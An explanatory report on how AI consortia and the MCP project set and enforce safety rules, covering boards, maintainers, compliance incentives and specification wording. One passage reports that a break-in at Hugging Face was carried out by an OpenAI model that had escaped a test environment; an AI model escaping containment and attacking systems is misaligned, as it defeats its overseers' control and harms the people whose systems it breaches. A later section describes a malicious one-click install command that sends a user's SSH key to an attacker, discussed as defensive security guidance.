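# Standards and Safety Guidelines for Open AI Projects: What a Consortium Can Enforce

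## What an AI consortium is and where its power comes from

An AI consortium is a body through which independent organisations jointly fund and govern AI projects or standards. One example is the AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with more than 50 companies, universities and public research bodies, including Intel, NASA and CERN. At the launch, it promised to set up a governing board and a technical oversight committee, which would establish "overall project standards and guidelines".

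The AI Alliance did not yet have a board when it launched. *Open source AI fights back* (Axios, 2023) reports that the alliance was relying in the meantime on guidance from another non-profit, the Partnership on AI, to keep open models away from bad actors. The article also reports critics' objection that a developer who releases a model and relies on an acceptable use policy has not done enough to prevent malicious use. The alliance got its boards in June 2025, when it had grown to more than 180 organisations and incorporated as two linked non-profits (AI Alliance, 2025). Its current rules include a reminder for project leaders to read out or show at formal meetings that taking part in the alliance does not commit anyone to use a particular technology, or to restrict the use or sale of one.

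The board can issue standards but has very little power to make anyone follow them. Its influence comes almost entirely from benefits it can grant and withdraw, which matter a great deal to some people and not at all to others.

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and pass on under the terms of its licence. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and the code. A maintainer is a person with the right to accept changes to a project. Open licences allow people who dislike the maintainers' decisions to start a fork, an independent continuation of the project from a copy of its open code or weights. This limits what any board can impose.

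In this report, a guideline is advice that a project or member may decline without any consequence under the rules. A requirement is a rule they must meet to keep a stated benefit, such as hosting or a certificate. The "standards and guidelines" of 2023 could have turned out to be either.

### Two newer consortia

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux, Kubernetes and many other open-source projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) in December 2025 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The AAIF focuses on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects AI applications to tools and data; Block contributed goose, a framework for building agents; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a particular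 project. By October 2026 the AAIF had ten projects, according to *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026), and 305 member organisations, according to its own figures (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The Open Secure AI Alliance is younger and has a narrower purpose: to build and share open tools for defending software and AI agents against attack. NVIDIA launched it in July 2026 with more than 35 founding partners. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco joined, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members*. Membership passed 120 within about a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The alliance has proposed SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, which would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near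 misses, warn affected parties, and turn recurring failures into shared controls. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* presents SAFE as a request for comments.

### Owned projects, members and downstream users

A consortium has the most control over the projects it owns. The AI Alliance runs some projects through its own legal entity and keeps their code, documents and issue lists in its own account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Its boards or their delegates decide whether such a project joins or leaves. The maintainers can still leave and fork the project (copy its code to start a separate one), but they would lose the account, the budget and the name.

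A consortium does not own its members, so its power over them comes only from the contract they signed. CDO Magazine reports that the AAIF is what the Linux Foundation calls a directed fund, a pool of members' money within the foundation's legal structure, with a board of members to direct the spending. The foundation runs other consortia in the same form, including one for confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on it. Its members sign *The Confidential Computing Consortium Fund Directed Fund Participation Agreement*, a binding contract that obliges them to pay nonrefundable fees and to comply with whatever policies the fund or the foundation's own board later adopts with notice. The obligation to comply with later policies is broad enough to cover a safety rule. The same charter limits how the board may use this power, since the board may not seek to exclude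 a member except on reasonable criteria that it applies to all members.

Downstream users are the people and organisations that build on or run a released project without being members. They usually far outnumber the members. When the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) launched, it counted more than 10,000 published MCP servers (programs that offer tools or data to AI applications through the protocol) and more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks that had adopted AGENTS.md. Hardly any of their developers can have signed anything with the AAIF. They are bound by the licence instead, and open licences impose few conditions. The AI Alliance puts the code and model weights of its own projects under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work and lists no forbidden purposes. The Alliance's boards can make an exception and approve a different licence where someone identifies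 a particular concern about safe use.

One company can hold all of these positions at once. Anthropic donated MCP, employs its lead maintainer, David Soria Parra, holds one of the AAIF's top-tier memberships and builds the protocol into its own products. In a dispute over MCP, the AAIF would therefore be dealing with Anthropic as a donor, a voter and a large user, and would have a different amount of leverage over it in each role.

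Other companies are not members at all. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* cites a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models and datasets, as a main reason why defenders need open tools. Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that the attacker was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. OpenAI was not a founding partner, and it is still not on NVIDIA's partner list, which has since grown to include Amazon. The alliance can publish advice on containing models under test, but OpenAI has no membership for it to withdraw.

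### What a consortium can withhold

The list is fairly short: a name, hosting, money, legal cover, certification and a vote.

The name is probably the most durable of these, because trademark law protects it and a fork cannot copy it. The Confidential Computing charter requires the Linux Foundation, or a company it controls, to hold every trademark connected with the consortium or its projects. That includes the marks for any conformance programme, which tests whether products meet a standard and lets those that pass carry a label. Certification is therefore a second use of the name. It also has the best chance of any item on the list of reaching beyond the membership, since a vendor that has never joined may still want the label if its customers ask for it.

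Hosting and money matter most to projects. A maintainer can move a repository in an afternoon, but can't as quickly replace the links to it, change contributors' habits or bring over the paid staff. The board approves the consortium's budget. A project that depends on the consortium for events, security reviews or test machines has more to lose than one whose maintainers are all paid by a large company.

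Legal support is a less visible benefit of membership. The AI Alliance centralises legal, compliance and intellectual-property work under its boards. The Agentic AI Foundation gives members in its two upper tiers access to a Linux Foundation programme that deters lawsuits from "non-practising entities", firms that hold patents to sue rather than to make products. It offers smaller members regular legal calls. Losing this support would have little effect on a company with several hundred lawyers, but a small company would struggle to buy it alone.

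The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) ties voting rights to paid membership. Platinum membership costs $350,000 and carries a guaranteed seat on the governing board, but all eight places are taken. Gold membership costs $200,000 and brings the right to nominate candidates for a shared seat. Silver membership costs between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on headcount. These prices apply to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Associate membership, open to approved non-profit, academic and government bodies, is free and has no vote. An earlier version of the foundation's *Members* page described the platinum benefit more directly, as influence over strategy, budget and the approval of new projects.

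This arrangement is awkward because the members with the most to lose from a sanction also vote on sanctions and pay for the staff. At list price, the eight platinum members pay a total of $2.8 million in dues. If the board expelled one, the consortium would lose $350,000 in dues and perhaps the work of the maintainers that company employs.

### When a member complies

A simple condition helps in thinking about all this. A rational member complies with a rule when

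b + q·s > c

where b is the private benefit that the member gets from complying, q is the chance that someone detects a breach, s is the loss that the member suffers from the sanction, and c is the cost of complying. The left side is what the member gains by following the rule, including the expected penalty that it avoids.

In an invented example, a consortium requires every member to commission outside security testing before releasing an agent. The testing and the delay cost one member $2 million (c) but save it $0.5 million in later bug fixes (b). If the consortium catches the member skipping the tests, the member loses its certificate and the sales that go with it, worth $3 million (s). With a detection chance of 0.2, the expected benefit of complying is $0.5 million + 0.2 × $3 million = $1.1 million, which is less than the $2 million cost, so the member defects. With a detection chance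 of 0.6, the benefit rises to $0.5 million + 0.6 × $3 million = $2.3 million, so the member complies.

Rearranging gives the break-even point, q = (c − b)/s, which here is 1.5/3, or one half. If the sanction cost this member less than $1.5 million, the member would do better by defecting even if the consortium caught every breach.

For a guideline, s is zero by definition and the condition becomes b > c, so members follow the advice if doing so is already in their interest. The same holds for downstream users who want nothing that the consortium can withhold. Turning a guideline into a requirement can raise s above zero, by an amount that depends on the member. Dues are a poor measure of s. A company that pays $200,000 for gold membership presumably values it at more than that, but expulsion would also save it the next year's dues, so it would lose only the difference between the membership's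 value and its price. For a large developer with a release date to keep, that difference could easily be smaller than the cost of a few weeks' delay.

A consortium can also work on the other terms. The AI Alliance's launch plans included a catalogue of vetted safety, security and trust tools, and sharing such tools lowers c for everyone who would otherwise have to build their own. The SAFE proposal is a harder case because a company learns little from reporting its own near miss and benefits mainly from other companies' reports. Its b is therefore small, its c includes embarrassment and possibly lawsuits, and q is close to zero because outsiders seldom hear of near misses. Confidential handling lowers c and is a sensible place to start, but the condition predicts few reports unless the alliance ties some benefit to reporting.

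The formula assumes that a consortium acts on what it finds. Suppose that in the invented example the board detects 60 per cent of breaches but is willing to punish only half of those, which is plausible given who sits on these boards. The left side then falls to 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = $1.4 million, and the member defects after all.

The formula also leaves out much of why people follow rules. Some engineers test their systems because they think it would be wrong not to, and would keep doing so even at a loss. Habit matters too, because once a check is part of the release process, somebody has to justify removing it. Reputation could be counted as part of s, but the consortium does not control it, since customers and journalists can punish a breach that the board ignores or ignore one that it condemns. The AI Alliance seems to count on this kind of outside pressure. If a member breaches the requirements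 for a project it runs with the alliance's support, the alliance reserves the right to "rally the community and its resources" towards a remedy, preferably the simplest one.

The costs also depend on what other members do. Much of the $2 million in the example comes from delay, which hurts mainly because a competitor ships first. If the competitors all run the same tests, nobody loses customers by waiting, and c falls towards what the testers charge.

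## How boards, technical committees and maintainers divide decisions

Nobody can punish a breach until someone has adopted a rule, and in these consortia the people who can adopt technical rules often don't control the money and the membership. For example, a contributor might find that agents built on an open project sometimes delete users' files without asking, and propose that the software require every agent to get a person's approval first. The change would slow some products down and annoy some of their users. Who can accept it, who can block it and where the contributor can turn after a refusal depend on which consortium hosts the project.

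### The AI Alliance: project leaders and two boards

In the AI Alliance, the contributor would go first to the project's leaders and probably wouldn't need to go further. This is because, under its governance rules, project leaders make the day-to-day decisions, and the boards and the steering committee generally stay out of them.

The division of decisions depends a little on who owns the project. The alliance usually delegates the work on its own projects, which it calls managed projects, to a leadership team. A supported project belongs to a member organisation, which checks that the project meets the alliance's minimum requirements. The alliance reviews this check and can end its support. Most of the requirements concern openness about who leads the project, how it makes decisions, and where its code, data and money came from. Project leaders must also commit to "open, safe, secure and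 responsible community development", but that phrase seems too general to settle whether an agent may delete a file.

The steering committee advises on strategy and oversees groups of projects. The contributor could ask it to take an interest, but it has no authority over the design of an individual project. Only the boards could make a rule binding on every project, because they set the project requirements.

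Each of the alliance's two non-profits has its own board. One is a charity, a 501(c)(3) under US tax law, which coordinates research, releases software and educates people about AI. The other is a trade association, a 501(c)(6), which can lobby and establish "commercial practices or standards". Either could plausibly be responsible for a rule about agents and file deletion.

The boards' membership has been shifting. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page showed a seat for co-founder Meta on each board, with the names still to be announced. By June the AI Alliance listed three directors for the trade association, from IBM, Aitomatic and BrightQuery, and none from Meta. In August the *Leadership* page listed only one, Anthony Annunziata of IBM. He also chairs the charity's board, which lists people from Aitomatic, BrightQuery, MLCommons and Common Crawl, with Yann LeCun as chief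 science adviser. Web pages often lag behind appointments, so the association may have unlisted directors. If the August list is complete, though, one IBM employee could adopt a commercial standard on behalf of an alliance with about 200 member organisations.

The AI Alliance promised a technical oversight committee at its launch, but its current structure, which has steering, operations and fundraising committees, does not include one. The steering committee comes closest, but it provides advice and general oversight, while boards that deal mainly with finance and law have the power to set requirements. Dean Wampler, the alliance's head of technology, guides the technical direction of its working groups.

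A technical committee with real authority could have heard the contributor's complaint against a project leader. But the governance rules provide no formal appeal, so the contributor can try to persuade a board member or fork the project.

### The AAIF: seats for paying members

The governing board of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) appointed a technical committee with one representative from each of the eight platinum members, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). David Nalley chairs the board and works for Amazon Web Services (AWS). The foundation's July 2026 list shows the same make-up, with Anthropic as chair, Microsoft as co-chair, and Block, OpenAI, Google, Cloudflare, Bloomberg and AWS in the other seats.

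The committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join, and the board gives final approval. The committee's role does not include redesigning projects the foundation already hosts, so the file-deletion proposal would not normally reach it. The committee meets every two weeks, and anyone may watch.

If the contributor's employer is a member, the contributor could instead take the idea to one of the foundation's working groups, which are open to every membership tier. The obvious choice is the security and privacy group, which is charged with developing best practices and testing methods for agents. Working groups write proposals for the board and the technical committee but cannot bind anyone themselves.

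Nalley wrote in February that platinum members chaired the working groups, with some chairs from the gold tier. But by May, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page, all seven chairs came from companies outside the platinum tier, including IBM, Cisco and Shopify. OpenAI and Google each supplied a co-chair. A mid-sized company can therefore strongly influence what a group proposes, but the platinum companies still decide on the proposal.

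Membership fees matter most on the board. In July the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page named eight directors. Seven came from platinum members, including the chair, from AWS, and the treasurer, from Google. The eighth, from Shopify, represented the gold members. Block had no director on the list, although its platinum membership guarantees it a seat. If the board decides by simple majority, five platinum members can outvote everyone else, whether or not Block fills its seat.

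Gold members get much less voting power for their money. Nalley's post lists 18 companies that joined as gold members in February, and the Agentic AI Foundation announced seven more in October, so at least 25 organisations probably share the one elected seat. A platinum member pays 1.75 times the gold fee but gets a whole vote, or roughly 14 times as much voting power per dollar. Silver members have no guaranteed representation on the board, though they can nominate people to various committees.

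The technical committee and the board are also weak checks on each other, because both draw almost entirely on the same eight companies. The *TAC Charter* of the Post-Quantum Cryptography Alliance (PQCA), by contrast, lets technical projects qualify for their own voting seats on the technical advisory committee and allows each company to nominate no more than two representatives.

### MCP: three grades of maintainer

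MCP kept its own governance when it joined the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), so proposals about MCP don't normally go to the foundation's board or technical committee. In the foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), David Soria Parra said that little had changed in the project's governance since the move.

The Model Context Protocol has three grades of maintainer. Ordinary maintainers look after one part of the project, such as the documentation or the software development kit for one programming language, and make decisions about it independently. Core maintainers steer the specification. They appoint and remove ordinary maintainers and can veto their decisions by majority vote. Lead maintainers appoint and remove core maintainers and can veto anything, a position that open-source developers call "benevolent dictator for life". Under the project's governance rules, lead maintainers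 should explain their reasoning in public.

If the contributor only wants approval prompts in one software kit, its maintainers can accept the change the same day. Making the prompts compulsory for everyone would mean changing the specification, and that requires a formal proposal (a SEP) sponsored by a working group.

Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for working groups, a group first tries "lazy consensus", in which silence counts as consent. Members have at least ten days to object to a significant proposal. A single member can block it by objecting in writing and either offering an alternative or saying what would resolve the problem. The group then votes, with a quorum of half its active members. Routine matters need a simple majority, and a change to the group's scope needs two-thirds.

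If the vote does not settle the matter, the group's lead refers it to the core maintainers, who choose one among them to resolve it. That maintainer should not work for the same organisation as any of the parties, and the group should get a first response within five working days. The group's lead can also close a proposal that does not fit the roadmap, but its author may appeal to the core maintainers.

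A proposal that succeeds in the working group still needs approval from the core maintainers, who vote on changes to the specification. Under the Model Context Protocol's contributor ladder, which defines each role, the lead maintainers are expected to step in only when governance is in dispute or the core maintainers cannot reach a decision. They may still veto the result of the core maintainers' vote. The escalation procedure ends with the lead maintainers, so a contributor cannot appeal their decision.

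### Who employs the maintainers

Anthropic employs both lead maintainers. In the Model Context Protocol announcement naming Den Delimarsky the second lead, Soria Parra introduced him as an Anthropic engineer who had previously worked at Microsoft. In October 2026, Gilbert still listed him as working at Anthropic in *Announcing the winners of the first AAIF Annual Technical Excellence Awards*.

The six other core maintainers work for five companies. Peter Alexander of Anthropic, Caitie McCaffrey of Microsoft and Kurtis Van Gent of Google joined the group in January 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026). Paul Carleton works at Anthropic, Clare Liguori at AWS and Nick Cooper at OpenAI. Anthropic therefore employs four of the eight people with a core maintainer's powers.

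Formally, maintainer positions belong to individuals, not companies. They have no term limit, and maintainers keep them when they change jobs. Soria Parra, for example, would keep the veto after moving to a competitor. The project also expects maintainers to put its interests above their employers'. Cooper is a core maintainer as an individual and also represents OpenAI on the AAIF's governing board.

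Personal seats don't fully free maintainers from their employers' influence. A maintainer's manager still decides how much of the week goes to MCP and whether a promotion follows. But engineers who have worked together on a protocol for two years may well trust each other's judgement over a product manager's, and a maintainer who can keep the seat after changing employers has some freedom to disagree.

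### Changing the rules of MCP

If the contributor now concludes that the real problem is the veto, changing it would require an amendment to MCP's governance, which only a lead maintainer may propose. Two-thirds of all core maintainers must then approve the amendment in a recorded vote, after at least five days for comment. LF Projects, LLC, the Linux Foundation company within which MCP legally exists, must also approve it.

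The number of votes needed to pass an amendment depends on whether the leads count as core maintainers. The governance rules describe them as part of the core maintainer group, which gives eight voters, so a two-thirds majority requires six votes. The published roster lists the leads separately, however, and if they do not vote on amendments, there are six voters and four votes are enough. The first reading is more likely to be right, because the contributor ladder explicitly counts the leads when core maintainers vote on release managers.

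| | Leads vote | Leads do not vote |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 8 | 6 |
| Votes needed to pass | 6 | 4 |
| Voters who work for Anthropic | 4 | 2 |
| Votes needed from outside Anthropic | 2 | 2 |
| Could the other four pass an amendment alone? | No | Yes |

On either reading, Anthropic's employees need at least two votes from other companies to change the rules. The maintainers from Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI can therefore stop a change the leads want, but cannot start one the leads do not want.

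The leads also control who votes. Four of the eight current voters are from Anthropic. If the leads added four core maintainers who sided with those four, the group would have eight of twelve votes, exactly two-thirds. LF Projects could still refuse its approval, and other companies would notice. The leads show no sign of planning this, and three of the four people who joined the core group in 2026 came from outside Anthropic.

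The restriction on proposals was deliberate. In *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*, Soria Parra (2025) argued that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the project's governance unstable. He wrote and sponsored the document, which he submitted four days before the AAIF launched. He also rejected a 30-day comment period as excessive, reasoning that the core maintainers meet regularly and that five days covers at least one meeting cycle. But they meet every two weeks, so a five-day comment period could open and close between meetings.

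The leads serve for life, and when one leaves, any remaining lead appoints the successor. The core maintainers choose a successor only if no lead is left. They then have 30 days to appoint one by majority vote, and they run the project by two-thirds vote until they do.

### How the IETF and the W3C handle objections

Two older standards bodies give dissatisfied contributors considerably more ways to contest a decision. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops many of the internet's technical standards. It has no paid membership tiers, and anyone may join a working group's mailing list and argue for a position.

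IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus", which Pete Resnick explained in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014). The chair judges whether the group has properly addressed every technical objection, rather than counting heads. The group can address an objection without giving the objector what they want. But if five people have found a serious flaw and nobody has answered them, there is no rough consensus, even if a hundred others are in favour. In an MCP working group, by contrast, a blocking objection leads to a vote, which the majority can win without answering the objection.

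The IETF also has four levels of appeal. Its standards process, which Scott Bradner set out in RFC 2026 (1996), lets people appeal if they believe a group ignored their views or made a technical choice bad enough to put the result in serious jeopardy. They have two months to appeal after the decision becomes public. The complaint goes first to the group's chair, and can then go to the area director responsible for the group, the steering group that approves standards, and finally the Internet Architecture Board. If an IETF group had dropped the file-deletion rule without discussing the danger, the contributor could have appealed at all four levels.

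The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is closer to the AAIF because organisations pay to belong, but an individual can still register a formal objection to a decision. If the staff cannot get the parties to agree, a council upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons. The council consists of the chief executive and the members of the W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group, most of whom the member organisations elect.

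Until 2023 that decision formally belonged to the W3C's founder and director, Tim Berners-Lee. The W3C then reorganised to do without a director and gave the decision to a panel. MCP has an arrangement similar to the W3C's earlier one, with a founder having the last word. It is much younger and may make the same change, though under its present rules a lead maintainer would have to suggest it.

### Expertise, fees and the last word

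Speed is one of the better arguments for leaving final decisions with maintainers. An objection at the IETF or the W3C can hold up a document for months, and some safety problems cannot wait that long. MCP has a separate private channel for vulnerability reports, and a maintainer who learns that attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability must tell a core or lead maintainer immediately while working on the fix.

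Maintainers also know more than most directors about the technology. Delimarsky co-authored the part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification that governs authorisation (which agents may reach which data), and he co-leads the project's security interest group. Few directors on any consortium's board could judge a change to that text as well as he can. A small group is also more likely to keep a design coherent. The MCP proposal that created the contributor ladder gives this as the reason for limiting the number of core maintainers, and it relies on delegation to handle the extra work. Coherence matters especially for safety because attackers look for places where two parts of a system rest on different assumptions.

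This arrangement can also create conflicts of interest. If someone challenges the authorisation design, a lead maintainer may have to rule on an objection to his own work. A rule that slows agents down could hurt Anthropic's products, and Anthropic employs both people who can veto it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How to Submit your Project to the AAIF* warns in general terms that many open-source projects are "effectively controlled by one organization", and calls this acceptable for a product but a liability for infrastructure.

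MCP has some protection against capture by one company, mostly in its rules for junior roles. A newcomer usually needs two sponsors from different organisations to become a member, although one core or lead maintainer is also enough. For senior roles, a lead maintainer can appoint a core maintainer directly.

Seats tied to fees deal with this concentration fairly well. Anthropic has one vote in eight on the AAIF's technical committee and would need four allies for an absolute majority. Paying members are also often the companies that will have to implement a rule, and they are more likely to do so if they helped write it. In *A Stronger Voice*, Pineda (2026) makes a related argument for involving members, who bring knowledge from running agents in production. Nalley, the board's chair, credits neutral governance with enabling OpenAI and Anthropic to jointly develop MCP Apps, an extension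 that lets tools show interactive screens inside a conversation. His role gives him an interest in making that claim, but the two companies compete hard and did ship the extension.

Fees select for companies that want to sell or use agents. Eight such companies may disagree on almost everything else but still share an interest in not slowing agents down. A person who loses files when an agent fails has no seat. Neither does a university researcher who studies such failures, because the free associate tier carries no vote. Adding more platinum seats would do little to represent either of them.

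Maintainers are probably better judges of a question like the file-deletion rule than a board of paying members, but the process is weak after they refuse a proposal. MCP already has a partial remedy, a rule that a core maintainer with no shared employer should settle working-group disputes. The project could extend that rule so that core maintainers from other companies review a lead's veto. McCaffrey, Van Gent, Liguori and Cooper could form such a panel today, but it would take a governance amendment, which only Soria Parra or Delimarsky can propose.

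## How a safety guideline becomes a requirement

If MCP's lead maintainers come to support the file-deletion proposal, the contributor still has to choose its wording. Nobody would object to "Agents should respect users' files." But "A client MUST get the user's approval before it calls a tool that deletes files" would require specific companies to rewrite their products, which would give them a reason to oppose it.

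### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Internet standards, including MCP, use a few capitalised words with fixed meanings. Bradner (1997) defined them for the IETF in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD lets a developer depart from a rule for a valid reason, after weighing the full consequences. MAY marks an optional feature, although software without the feature still has to work with software that has it.

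Bradner advised standards writers to use these words sparingly, where systems need a rule to work together or where it limits behaviour that could cause harm. Requiring approval before deletion qualifies because unapproved deletion could cause harm. He also warned against imposing a particular method unnecessarily, so the contributor would do better to require the approval and let each developer design the dialog.

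A MUST is absolute only within the specification. If a developer ignores it, the software does not conform, but there is no other consequence unless somebody refuses to connect to the software, certify it or buy it.

To be enforceable in practice, a clause also needs a named actor, an act that others can observe, and a test that separates compliance from breach. Some of MCP's security principles lack one or more of these. One principle is that users must "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". If a user clicks through without understanding, it is unclear whether the maker of the client, the maker of the server or nobody has broken the rule. Developers are also asked to "consider privacy implications", which they can do without leaving a trace. Without a test, the chance of detecting a breach (q in the earlier formula) is close to zero, so even a severe sanction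 deters very little.

Courts can enforce vague standards such as "reasonable care" because their judges are independent of the parties and can draw on a long record of earlier cases. A consortium's board could in principle enforce "responsible" in the same way, but a board of competing companies has neither that independence nor that record. Under a charter like the Confidential Computing Consortium's, which requires reasonable criteria for exclusion, a member facing expulsion for irresponsibility would have an easy defence.

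### From proposal to final text

The MCP project introduced SEPs in July 2025, modelling them on proposals for the Python and Rust programming languages. Authors first submitted them as GitHub issues. By the end of November 2025, the project had moved them to pull requests, which are proposed edits to a project's files that others can discuss line by line. By then, Model Context Protocol (2025) also made a proposal's sponsor responsible for updating its status.

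Under the Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines*, the contributor would take the idea to the working group that covers the area, get its sponsorship and build a working prototype, since the core maintainers do not accept a design document without code. A proposal with no sponsor can stay open as a draft pull request but is not yet in the formal process. After 180 days the core maintainers close it and mark it dormant, though the author can revive it by finding a sponsor.

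Once a group agrees, one person sponsors the proposal on its behalf, reviews the text and puts it on the agenda of the core maintainers' fortnightly meeting. The maintainers accept the proposal, reject it or send it back with comments. They look for a working prototype, a clear benefit to MCP's users, community support, and a fit with the roadmap and design principles. Every author has to state the proposal's security implications, even if there are none, but safety is not a separate criterion.

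Before an accepted proposal becomes a rule, its author has to write the specification text and complete a reference implementation, which is working code that demonstrates the change. If the change affects behaviour that another program can observe, someone also has to add a conformance test. The sponsor then checks everything and marks the proposal final.

A recent change to the MCP specification turned a SHOULD into a MUST. MCP servers can ask a client to put a question to the user, and earlier versions of the specification recommended that servers do so only while handling a request from that client. SEP-2260, a proposal from February 2026, made this compulsory. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the new version explains that a user should never get a prompt "out of nowhere". The maintainers froze the text on 21 May, gave developers ten weeks to try it and scheduled publication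 for 28 July, a little over five months after the proposal. The rule was fairly easy to tighten because a client can tell at once whether a question belongs to a request it has made.

### SEP-1024: show the command and ask

Installing software is a harder case. A local MCP server is a program that runs on the user's computer, often with access to the user's files. Some AI applications let people install one with a single click on a link. The link contains a command, which the application runs.

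Delimarsky (2025) warned in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* that an attacker could put any command in such a link and spread the link through documentation or social media. An example command in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* installs a package and then sends the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other machines, to the attacker's website.

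Delimarsky, now one of MCP's two lead maintainers, submitted the proposal on 22 July 2025 as SEP-1024. The Model Context Protocol index of proposals lists it as final and on the standards track, the category for changes to the protocol rather than for general advice. It applies to any client that offers one-click installation of local servers. Before running an installation command, the client MUST:

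- show the exact command, with all its arguments and without cutting it short
- warn that the operation may be dangerous
- require a clear act of approval, such as clicking a button
- let the user cancel, and stop if the user does not approve

The clause is well drafted because it identifies who has to act, and anyone can test it by making a link to a harmless server and clicking it. The ban on cutting the command short closes a loophole, since a client could otherwise display only the harmless-looking first half of a long command.

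The rule also required little new work from some of the companies it affected. Delimarsky noted that the code editors Visual Studio Code and Cursor already showed consent dialogs. For them, b was already greater than c, and SEP-1024 was mostly a description of their existing practice. Any effect it had would have been on smaller clients.

SEP-1024's header lists no sponsor, and its entry for a reference implementation is "N/A", although the Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)* defines a final proposal as one with a complete reference implementation. These gaps are probably there because SEP-1024 dates from the month the project introduced the SEP process. Under the current rules, it would need both a sponsor and a prototype.

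The rule's current status is also surprisingly hard to determine. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025), which lists what changed in the November 2025 version, does not mention SEP-1024. It records only an update to the security guidance, which a blog post by Auth0, a company that sells login software, connects with the proposal. The guidance then had a web address within the specification but is now among the tutorials. The MUSTs are still there, almost unchanged, but a developer who reads only the specification could easily miss them. Bradner wrote that the force of these words depends on the standing of the document that contains them, and a tutorial has little standing.

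Under the same guidance, clients SHOULD also run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. A consent dialog works only if the user can read a command and recognise the danger, which most people can't. Delimarsky lists the approval of malicious commands despite the dialog as a remaining risk. A sandbox is a stronger protection because it would limit the damage even then. The guidance probably uses the weaker SHOULD because a sandbox takes more work to build and can break legitimate servers that need wide access.

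No test in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) suite has to cover the dialog that SEP-1024 requires. An MCP rule proposed in March 2026 requires a test for each new proposal, but only for behaviour that another program can detect. It exempts rules about what a client displays and proposals that were already final. SEP-1024 also specifies no consequence for a client that ignores it, so for now it has roughly the effect of a guideline, although it is worded as a requirement.

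### What the protocol cannot see

The exemption for displays reflects a technical limit. When an agent uses a tool, the client sends the server a message with the tool's name and inputs. That message looks the same whether the user read a warning and approved the action, clicked without looking, or never saw a dialog. The maintainers could add a field that means "the user approved this", but a carelessly written client could fill it in automatically.

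The Model Context Protocol specification sets out principles on user consent, data privacy and tool safety, but states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Instead, developers SHOULD build "robust consent and authorization flows", document the security implications, add access controls, follow best practices and consider privacy. The current version, published in July 2026, keeps this wording. The principles on consent and privacy date from the first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024).

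One of the principles would already cover the contributor's case, and it is broader than anything the contributor wanted: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." (A host is the AI application that contains the client.) The "must" is in lower case, and the specification gives such words their technical meaning only when they are in capitals, so a developer who skips the consent step goes against the sentence's plain meaning but doesn't break a formal requirement.

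The contributor could put a formal duty on servers instead. MCP has a message that lets a server ask the user to confirm something, and the July release announcement illustrates it with the question "Delete 3 files?" A rule that file-deleting servers MUST send this question would be testable, because the question travels between two programs. A tester could connect to the server, ask it to delete a file and see whether the question arrives. The test could not show that a person answered, because a client could be set to reply "yes" every time.

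### Does MCP have binding security rules?

*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) states that the MCP specification does not define normative (binding) security requirements. The document is an individual draft that Syed submitted to the IETF in June 2026, and it expires on 3 December. Anyone can submit such drafts, and the IETF does not endorse them.

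The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) contains more than twenty uses of MUST or MUST NOT. Many concern access tokens, which let a client use a service on someone's behalf. A server MUST reject a token issued for a different service and MUST NOT pass a client's token on to another one. Otherwise, an attacker could use a token meant for one service at another. Clients MUST also use a safeguard against stolen login codes, and MUST refuse to continue if the login service does not advertise support for it. These clauses specify who must do what, and a tester can check them by presenting a token issued for another service or by removing the login service's notice that it supports the safeguard.

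Syed wrote before the July version came out, but the version then in force also had binding rules. For example, the November 2025 list of changes includes a clarification that servers must refuse web requests from invalid origins, which helps stop a malicious website from reaching a server on the user's machine.

Syed does have a point about coverage. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every implementation to support the base protocol but makes other components optional, including authorisation. A developer who leaves out authorisation avoids most of these MUSTs. Many of the weaknesses Syed describes also arise inside the tools. An attacker can make a tool that fetches web pages retrieve secrets from a company's internal network, and a file tool may expose far more folders than it needs. The authorisation rules do little about either problem. Syed proposes that servers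 MUST check the real destination of each web request and MUST limit file tools to the smallest necessary set of directories.

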